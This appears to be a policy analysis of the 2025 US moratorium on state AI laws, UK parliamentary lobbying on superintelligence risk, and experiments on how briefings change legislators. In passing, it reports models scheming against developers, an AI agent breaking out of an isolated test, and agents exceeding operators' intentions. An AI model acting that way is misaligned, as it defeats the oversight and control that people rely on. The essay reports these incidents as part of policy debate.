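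Representative Jay Obernolte, who supported the ban, called part of the attorneys general's argument "spurious" in Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). He was partly right, because a state could still have used an ordinary fraud law against a company that cheated customers through a chatbot. But the exception for general laws protected only rules that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Duties to tell job applicants about AI, or to assess whether a model could escape its developer's control, have no non-AI equivalent.

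Ending the ban early would also have been harder than passing it. At a hearing in May, Obernolte said "no one wants this to be 10 years", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Members Spar Over 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. But the ban needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while a federal law to replace it would normally have needed 60 votes. Companies already free from state rules would also have had less reason to help pass a federal law. Supporters could answer that waiting would make a national standard harder to agree on, because states would defend their laws once they were in force.

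### What House members knew

The House had eleven days between the release of the text and the final vote. The analysis available in that time included law firms' summaries and the attorneys general's letter. A subcommittee also held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, the day before the vote. It had scheduled the hearing before the ban appeared, but members used it to argue about the ban. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, complained that Republicans had "sprung it on everyone".

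Haykel's study of which state laws were at risk is dated June 6, two weeks after the House voted. Before the vote, a member who wanted to know how the ban would affect their state's laws would have needed an aide to work it out.

The leadership finished the full bill at 10:40 p.m. on May 21, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). It was 1,037 pages long, and members had about eight hours before the vote, so finishing it would have meant reading more than two pages a minute through the night. The AI section was only about 450 words, by PolitiFact's count, but members had to know to look for it.

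The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". She said at a hearing two days later that she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, MeriTalk reported.

The New York Times also described the regrets of Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, but he had missed a different provision, on judges' power to hold people in contempt. Flood told the Washington Examiner (*AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*) that he had no problem with the ban on state AI laws. So Greene is the clear case of a member who missed the ban, and there is no reliable count of others who did.

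Greene could have known about the ban, since the text had been public for a week and a half and Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he had raised it during the debate. But members can easily ignore a warning from the other party when they expect that party to oppose everything in a bill.

### One vote on hundreds of subjects

A member who thinks a bill's tax cuts do 100 points of good and its ban on state AI laws does 20 points of harm should vote yes. A colleague who likes both provisions should also vote yes, and so should one who wants the tax cuts but has never heard of the ban. All three votes look the same in the record, so the House result is almost no evidence of what members thought of state AI laws.

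Bundling also gives members less reason to find out about a provision like the ban. Knowing about the ban helps a member only if it could change what the member does, and by the evening of May 21 nearly every Republican was going to vote yes. An aide with a free hour could do more good by checking how the bill would affect a local hospital.

Members could also assume that the Senate would fix any mistakes. Representative Blake Moore, a member of the Republican leadership, told NOTUS that he had voted for defence bills containing things he knew the Senate would take out, because "you've got to move it along". This is reasonable for one member, but if every member does it, no one in the House has decided whether the provision should become law.

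The ban's supporters may have done the same. Obernolte said in February 2026 that it began as "a messaging amendment" and that he never expected it to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said this after the ban had failed, when he had a reason to play it down, but his account fits the text, little of which dealt with what would follow the ten years.

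A close vote gives power to a member willing to risk the whole bill over one provision. If Greene had known about the ban and voted no, the bill would have failed 214 to 215 unless the leadership changed another member's mind. She could probably have had the ban removed by threatening to vote no. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who disliked the ban, told the Washington Examiner that only such a threat was likely to change the text.

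### From state AI laws to rural broadband

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to satisfy the Byrd Rule. His June 5 version tied it to a $42.45 billion federal programme that funds internet connections in poorly served areas. States that regulated AI could lose grants the government had already committed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Democrats on the committee asked Cruz to let them debate and amend the text in committee before it went to the full Senate.

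Later versions added $500 million to the programme for AI, and Cruz said only states that took the new money would have to pause their laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website gave the example of Utah, which had an AI law and a $317 million grant. If Utah received the same share of the new money as of the old, it would get about $3.7 million. Utah could easily refuse that sum and keep its law if Cruz was right, but if Cantwell was right, it would have to give up either the law or the $317 million grant.

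The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, at first accepted Cruz's approach. On June 26 Bloomberg reported that she had asked him to rewrite it, and a new draft appeared the next day. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, found that the new draft fixed nearly all the broadband problems the center had identified.

Because of the budget rules, a senator considering the ban by then had to decide whether one phrase about appropriations endangered rural internet service, which has little to do with whether states should regulate AI. Linking the ban to internet funding also brought in new opponents. Groups warned states about the $42 billion, and this "backfired" on Cruz, according to an Axios report republished by the Economic Security Project.

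### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most prominent Republican opponent. She wanted to protect children's safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt both kinds of law.

The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the wording probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A law written to stop AI from copying voices will burden AI more than other technology, so a court could find that the exemption didn't apply to it.

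Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, and the activist Mike Davis called Blackburn's office to change her mind, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Late that day she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. Cruz then urged senators to support the removal and voted for it himself early on Tuesday morning.

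### How to read 99 to 1

Some of this was real deliberation. LawAI's legal analysis identified a flaw in the text, the analysis reached the senator who needed it, and she changed her position within a day. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her public explanation that the ban could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", which matches the flaw LawAI had found. But that flaw concerned whether the exemption worked, and the Senate never held a full debate on which AI laws should be left to the states.

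Political pressure against the ban was also strong. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did legislators from all 50 states and the 40 attorneys general, according to Inside Privacy. Groups that rarely agree, from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, also opposed it. Republican senators could dismiss objections from Democrats more easily than objections from their own governors.

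Neither explains why the margin was so large. Three other Republicans, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Rand Paul, had objected to the ban. If they had joined all 47 senators on the Democratic side, the vote to remove it would have been tied 50-50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Blackburn's vote would have made 51, and Susan Collins of Maine, who also sponsored the removal, would probably have made 52. This is only a guess from public statements, but it suggests that Cruz would have lost narrowly.

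The other 47 or so votes probably came from senators who saw no point in defending a ban that its main supporter had given up. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote against removal, but he may not have been voting for the ban. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was voting against all amendments on principle. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 the same day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie.

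The result is therefore weak evidence of how senators would vote on frontier AI. A writer at Transformer thought a ban covering only laws like SB 1047, aimed at extreme risks, would probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn did accept the ban when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and musicians. The case for preemption is also strongest for frontier AI. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules on training can affect everyone, while its rules on how local employers use AI mostly affect that state.

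### The executive order

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to bar state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to identify state AI laws that burden developers too heavily. According to Route Fifty, the order exempts several subjects, including children's safety, data centres and how states buy AI for their own use. The exemption for children's safety might have satisfied Blackburn.

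Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the executive order mostly creates uncertainty for states and companies. A state that fears a dispute with the federal government may weaken or drop a bill, which saves companies money but gives the public no federal protection in return. The order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law seven months later, and SB 53 remains in force.

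### The Great American AI Act

By February 2026 Obernolte was arguing that preemption and federal rules should come "in the same piece of legislation". On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined the two. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), they asked companies, researchers and the public for comments before introducing it. This gave other members far more time to study it than they had for the 2025 ban.

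The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would face outside audits twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. The ban is narrower than the one the House passed in 2025, but it targets the laws that matter most for frontier AI. A legislator would need to compare the federal audits with what California, New York and Illinois already require, because auditing twice as often is no improvement if the auditor checks less. A state that found a gap in the federal rules also couldn't fill it until the three-year ban ended.

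The line between developing AI and using it could also be hard to draw. If a state requires companion chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, a company may have to change how it trains its model. Courts would have to decide whether the requirement regulated AI development.

House Democrats, unions and consumer groups opposed the draft within days, according to Tech Times. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft also bundled measures together, which had been a problem on a larger scale before. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that it would, among other things, extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The R Street Institute had warned a year earlier that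 a large AI bill would probably "fail under its own weight", and that narrow measures had a better chance.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill covers only frontier AI and would set national standards for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. A vote on it would reveal much more about members' views of frontier AI than the 2025 votes did. But if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

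## Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction risk

Since late 2024, advisers from the British campaign group ControlAI have been telling members of the UK's legislatures, usually one at a time, that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The group had no bill to support or oppose in its first year, whereas the groups that fought in the US Senate over state AI laws had a few weeks to prepare for a vote.

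The advisers write to members without an introduction and keep writing until they get an answer. They offer a 45-minute briefing, and at the end they ask the member to sign a public statement. They then encourage signatories to raise the subject in articles, debates and amendments.

### What happens in a briefing

García Martínez, who leads this work, opens her briefings with the 2023 statement on extinction risk because she thinks she lacks the authority to make the claim herself. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out that the heads of the leading AI companies signed too. If a member suspects the executives are hyping their products, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

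A member with no technical training has to rely on somebody, so this is a reasonable way to begin. But a list of signatories leaves out the experts who disagree. The statement also calls for making the risk a priority but includes no estimate of how large the risk is.

She then explains how developers train AI systems. She quotes Dario Amodei's guess that people understand "maybe" 3% of how the systems work, and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She avoids jargon and keeps the arguments short, because a member who signs will have to explain the decision to constituents and colleagues.

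García Martínez next shows members evidence that the public cares. ControlAI worked with the polling company YouGov on a survey in which 79% of people wanted a British AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. García Martínez also brings newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep. This evidence helps a member judge whether supporting regulation is popular, but not whether developers could prove that their systems are safe or what the public would lose if they couldn't.

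On the comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, García Martínez writes that a critic has to deny either that such industries need strict safety standards or that AI is comparable to them. But a critic could accept both points and still oppose a particular law. Medicines regulators approve some drugs with dangerous side effects because patients would be worse off without them, so a regulator that treated AI like a medicine would also have to weigh AI's benefits.

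The briefing ends with the request. The statement cites the experts' warning. It says that "specialised AIs" in science and medicine boost growth and public services, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

Members also want something to do after signing. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls one who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

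### What the advisers learned about members

García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the members she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, and a staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Members' small staffs rarely included anyone with time to research AI, and some peers (members of the House of Lords) had no staff.

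She had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but found that party mattered less than whether someone had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. Members and staff liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions". Several told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

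These are one campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to meet her. She knows that parliamentarians are polite to visitors, so she judges a meeting by whether the member signs or introduces a colleague.

### How many signed

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample and peers 35%. Most of the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

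In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later, lgonza and a co-writer put the rate at about 48.5% in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. They counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses.

The 48.5% rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met an adviser. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if each had been with a different member, only about 80 would have signed at that rate, so roughly 45 or more of the 125 probably signed by e-mail or before their meeting.

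MPs and staff who saw an early version of the statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. According to García Martínez, the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters started introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. Legislators take cues from colleagues on most subjects, but this makes the later signatures weaker evidence of the argument's strength than the early ones.

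She also describes support as spreading "faster and faster", but the totals do not support this. The campaign had passed 100 signatories by late December 2025, after about a year of systematic briefings, or roughly eight a month. It then added at most 25 in more than four months. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". The advisers may have been spending more time on amendments and debates by then.

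### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to find out whether 125 signatures was a good result. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures for ControlAI come from ControlAI.

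| Campaign | Support it gathered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years |
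| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months |
| Results UK, an anti-poverty charity | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs' signatures on a motion | 3.5 years |

The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of any campaign in the comparison, with fewer resources. That is impressive for about three advisers with no contacts in Parliament, working on an unfamiliar subject. But the ranking depends on what is counted. The People's Pledge signed up about seven MPs a month, while ControlAI signed up about three, because more than half of its signatories were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge had the advantage of an already popular cause. The 16 months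 counted for ControlAI also start in December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September.

One of the percentages also looks wrong. The study reports that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 signatories are from the devolved legislatures. Including the nearly 280 seats there lowers the share to a little over 7%, about the same as the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge.

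The study also classes ControlAI's statement as a high-commitment request. The word "extinction" makes it awkward to sign, but a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to carry out party policy. According to the House of Lords Library, Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies making the most powerful models.

A signature also doesn't show that a member would vote for a particular bill or accept its drawbacks. There is no group of similar members who weren't briefed, so nobody knows how many of those briefed would have become worried about AI anyway. García Martínez herself credits some of the interest to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The Big Ask, the only campaign in the table that led directly to a major law (the Climate Change Act 2008), had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

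The authors nevertheless call further funding for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. To support this, they would have to show how signatures lead to laws, which they acknowledge is still uncertain, and how much those laws would reduce the risk, which they do not estimate.

### Industry's meetings with ministers

AI companies have focused on government ministers. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-writer counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with companies and other groups they class as pro-AI. Of these, 314, or nearly five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the lead department on AI. They found about one ministerial meeting with ControlAI across the whole government.

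The reported ratio at the lead department was 8.7 industry voices for every other voice. Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined. These figures do not quite fit together, because 28 non-industry meetings and a ratio of 8.7 to 1 imply about 244 industry meetings rather than 314. One figure may be a count of meetings and another a count of participants.

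The authors warn against reading too much into the numbers. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and ControlAI chose to concentrate on ordinary MPs and peers, so the figures are not directly comparable. The records also omit informal contact and meetings with MPs, political advisers and officials, so 530 is a minimum. The industry total also includes meetings regardless of what was said, so a company asking for a data centre and one asking for safety rules would both add to it.

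Still, a minister who hears mostly from companies is likely to know more about what a rule would cost them than about the harm it might prevent. An MP may hear from a different mix of people, but companies don't have to win over many MPs if ministers already agree with them, because the government usually decides which bills get enough time to pass.

### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished issue advocates, who try to narrow a politician's choice to one option or a few, from honest brokers, who try to widen it or at least explain the options and what each would do. He considered both roles legitimate, but was more worried about advocates who present their preferred policy as if science alone required it.

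ControlAI is openly an issue advocate. García Martínez urges other campaigners to admit what they are unsure of and to give every party the same message. An advocate can follow this advice and still leave a member without much of what they need, because Pielke's "honest broker" has to present the range of options as well as make true statements.

The campaign statement attributes AI's benefits to specialised systems and the danger to superintelligent ones, so banning superintelligence appears to sacrifice almost nothing. Some people, including Amodei, expect great medical progress from very capable general systems. A member who takes that possibility seriously has to count the lost progress as a harm of the ban. But members may reasonably give those benefits very little weight if they think nobody could control such a system, since nobody would live to enjoy them.

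Campaigners reply that industry already makes the case for benefits, and the lobbying that members described to García Martínez supports this claim. If members hear only from companies, even a one-sided briefing about the dangers makes their information more balanced. Courts also rely on each side to argue its own case, but they make both sides address the same question. An MP might hear from a company about AI that reads X-rays and from ControlAI about human extinction, without learning from either how much a ban would reduce the risk or which useful products it would prevent.

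The House of Lords Library comes closer to being an honest broker. Its staff wrote a 15-minute briefing for a Lords debate in January 2026 on keeping advanced AI under control. They described AI's benefits and the disagreement about whether loss of control would ever become a serious risk. They explained that people might lose control by gradually handing over too many decisions, or because a system actively undermined its overseers. They also summarised proposals from four organisations, including ControlAI's proposed ban, compulsory testing before release, emergency plans for AI developers and an international "off switch".

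A peer could find a middle course in that list, but not in a request to sign one statement. However, the Library did not estimate what the proposals would cost or achieve, and it could not tell from a written briefing whether a reader had misunderstood something. Neutral briefings also go out of date. This one reported that experts agreed current AI systems could not undermine human control, and within seven months an AI agent had exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test.

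### What peers did with the briefings

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on January 8 by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight".

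Other peers made points that also appear in García Martínez's briefings. Baroness Foster said AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3%. They could have learned these points elsewhere, but García Martínez had chosen "grown, not built" as a memorable line that members could repeat.

About half of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister named a benefit of AI, such as faster diagnosis or flood warnings. Baroness Bennett, from the Green Party, doubted that the current approach to AI would reach human-level intelligence. Baroness Kidron was more concerned that Britain was becoming dependent on American companies. None of the speakers estimated what a ban would cost or how much it would reduce the risk.

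Fairfax built the debate around a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. In the longer passage that the Library provided, McCallum also called himself a "tech optimist" and said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." Fairfax left this out, so the quotation lost some of its meaning. He also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI escapes from its maker.

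Baroness Harding had the most practical idea for weighing AI's benefits and harms. She wanted an inquiry like the one the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982 on human embryo research, another technology that promised a great deal and frightened people. Warnock's inquiry led to a rule, now about 40 years old, that researchers could not keep embryos beyond 14 days. Harding wanted a similar inquiry for AI because the government's AI Security Institute studies what models can do, not what they should do.

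She asked again on January 26, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered by describing the institute's existing research (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). When Lord St John of Bletso asked what superintelligence might do to jobs and the economy, Lloyd talked about its capabilities and human control instead.

Three days later Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI for its support, led a debate on an international moratorium. The Church Times reported that he first described how AI could boost the economy and improve public services. Hansard records that one speaker called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible while Donald Trump was president. According to *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026), the minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI.

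### Amendment NC12

On March 18, 2026, MPs proposed NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organization's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

New clause 12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but only if there were a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

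This power is easier to weigh than a ban. It would have few downsides until a minister used it, and it would give the government an option in a crisis. Using it could do a lot of harm, since a data centre may run hospital software as well as a dangerous AI system. It would also do nothing about a system running in another country, and the UK relies mostly on American models.

The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. Lgonza and the co-writer call its tabling the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but MPs can table an amendment without the House ever debating it. In September the government still used the future tense for the bill, saying it "will" strengthen Britain's defences.

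### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced a much stricter measure on September 8, 2026. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In his speech, he spoke of AI's "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but argued that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from that spring, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer can't test for that before building the system, so the draft also restricts "precursors". These include AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks or obtain money independently, and those that do AI research without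 a person approving each main stage.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Someone accused of developing it intentionally could not use the benefits they had hoped for as a defence.

That last rule makes sense if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, since good intentions would not make it safer. It also means that courts could not weigh the benefits, so Parliament would have to do so before passing the law. The draft requires ministers to explain how each precaution against precursors would reduce the risk and to justify any restriction as necessary, but not to estimate the medical or economic progress that the restrictions might prevent.

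A British ban would remove little of the risk by itself if companies could build the same system in the United States or China, so its value depends mainly on whether other countries follow. If, for illustration, it had a 1% chance of leading to a treaty that halved the global risk, it would remove 0.5% of the risk on average. A legislator could compare that with the research Britain might lose. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Baroness Harding had mentioned the fear that technologists would "simply go elsewhere".

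More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill in a letter dated September 11. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation.

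The government said the bill was not the right approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had set out the government's position the day before Sobel introduced the bill. Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*, described that summer's incidents in which AI agents went beyond their operators' intentions, and warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI's abilities outran the means of controlling it. But Narayan also argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. The government's response included £115 million for work on AI and biological threats and for a team to handle incidents involving AI agents, but no new legal duties for frontier developers.

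The government may still take narrower measures. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring measures aimed at national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

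Without government support, Sobel's bill has very little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual MPs compete for a few Fridays of debating time. If MPs don't reach a bill before the end of the day, a single objection stops it from going further that day. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for Friday, November 13, 2026.

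## Experiments on whether information changes what legislators do

Without a comparison group, ControlAI can't tell how many of its signatories would have come to share its view anyway. Researchers elsewhere have addressed this problem by randomly choosing which officials receive information, then comparing them with officials who don't.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether an official learns a fact, cites evidence in a speech or a bill, or makes a different decision. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Lord Goldsmith cited evidence when he quoted Dario Amodei's guess that people understand about 3% of how AI systems work, but the quotation doesn't show whether the figure changed his mind. An aide can also look for studies to cite after the member has picked a side.

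### Learning a fact

Some politicians will pay to learn a research finding. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian local officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Each official then learned the location and sample size of one real study of such a programme. They could buy its result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they offered tickets worth about $36.

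Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. On average, officials did not give more weight to good news than to bad, or to findings that matched what they already thought, though the test for this was not very precise.

Danish councillors did worse with a subject they had argued about for years, whether private companies should provide public services. In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 replied. Some saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two invented schools and had to say which school did better. Anyone who worked out the percentages could see the answer, because 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. Other councillors did the same exercise for road maintenance.

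About three-quarters of councillors chose correctly when the researchers called the suppliers A and B, but their answers depended on their politics when the researchers called them public and private. Councillors with the strongest views got the answer right 84% to 98% of the time when it suited those views, and 38% to 61% of the time when it didn't. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information in a way that protects existing beliefs.

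The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors compared two providers of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its political supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. This was mainly because councillors who liked the correct answer found it more often, while those who disliked it did about as badly as before. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could be due to chance.

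Ordinary Danes showed a similar bias, but *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found that politicians are more resistant than the public to attempts to correct it. According to *Biased by Design?*, a short summary of the research, politicians are also more likely to become more committed to their beliefs when the evidence contradicts them.

The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible if politicians learn readily from evidence unless it conflicts with a position they care about. An AI bill can raise some questions on which few members have long-held views, such as whether a developer should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, and others on which many do, such as whether the government regulates business too much.

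### Citing evidence

In 2019 Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of a way to get Congress to use more research (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). They recruited 96 congressional offices and focused on child and family policy. In the offices assigned to the programme, a policy associate asked aides what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The programme then matched each office with a team of researchers, who met the aides and could write briefs, testify or comment on draft bills. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

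About six months later, aides in the programme rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but no more highly as a way to make a particular decision or to defend or attack proposals.

Crowley and colleagues also read the 405 bills on children and families that the 96 offices introduced in six months, and found that 108 used research in some way. They report that 23% more of the offices in the programme introduced at least one bill that used research. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce any bill on children and families, so the programme changed what the bills contained.

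This is better evidence than a survey of satisfied aides, because anyone can check the text of a bill. But a bill counted as using research if it cited a finding or merely called for a new study. The count doesn't show whether the research was sound, or whether the sponsor would have proposed the same policy without it. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) reported a later randomised trial with state legislators, but they measured the use of research in public discourse, which is also a form of citing.

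Offices seem to want this sort of help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot of the congressional programme in which ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, including for briefs, speakers and policy analysis.

Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that juvenile justice bills naming a type of study, such as a randomised trial, were 65% more likely to get out of committee. This doesn't show that the citations helped, and neither does the similar finding about bills in Congress. Citing research also doesn't give the parties a common set of facts. Between 1995 and 2021 both parties cited more research in their policy documents, but Democratic and Republican committees and their allied think tanks had very little overlap in the studies they cited, according to The Journalist's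 Resource.

### Deciding differently

The most direct evidence that a briefing can change a legislator's decision comes from an experiment on veterans' bills. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked with a bipartisan veterans' caucus in an unnamed US state. A caucus staffer met 76 legislators one at a time and briefed each on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 pending. The staffer handed over a short summary of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

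Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of the others. The difference amounts to about one extra cosponsor for every five meetings. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor vote, which everyone would have noticed, so the briefings did more than alert legislators to bills they had overlooked.

The briefings mainly affected legislators who often supported the same sponsor's other bills, and hardly affected those who rarely did. The briefings therefore mostly helped people act on views they were already inclined to hold, and Zelizer warns that better information can increase polarisation in this way.

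One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the staffer pointed out. Of the legislators who heard about the error, 76% voted for the bill, compared with 93% of the rest. Zelizer picked out this single bill afterwards, but it is rare evidence that a briefing can make legislators more critical as well as more supportive. The briefing may also have misled some legislators, because the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote.

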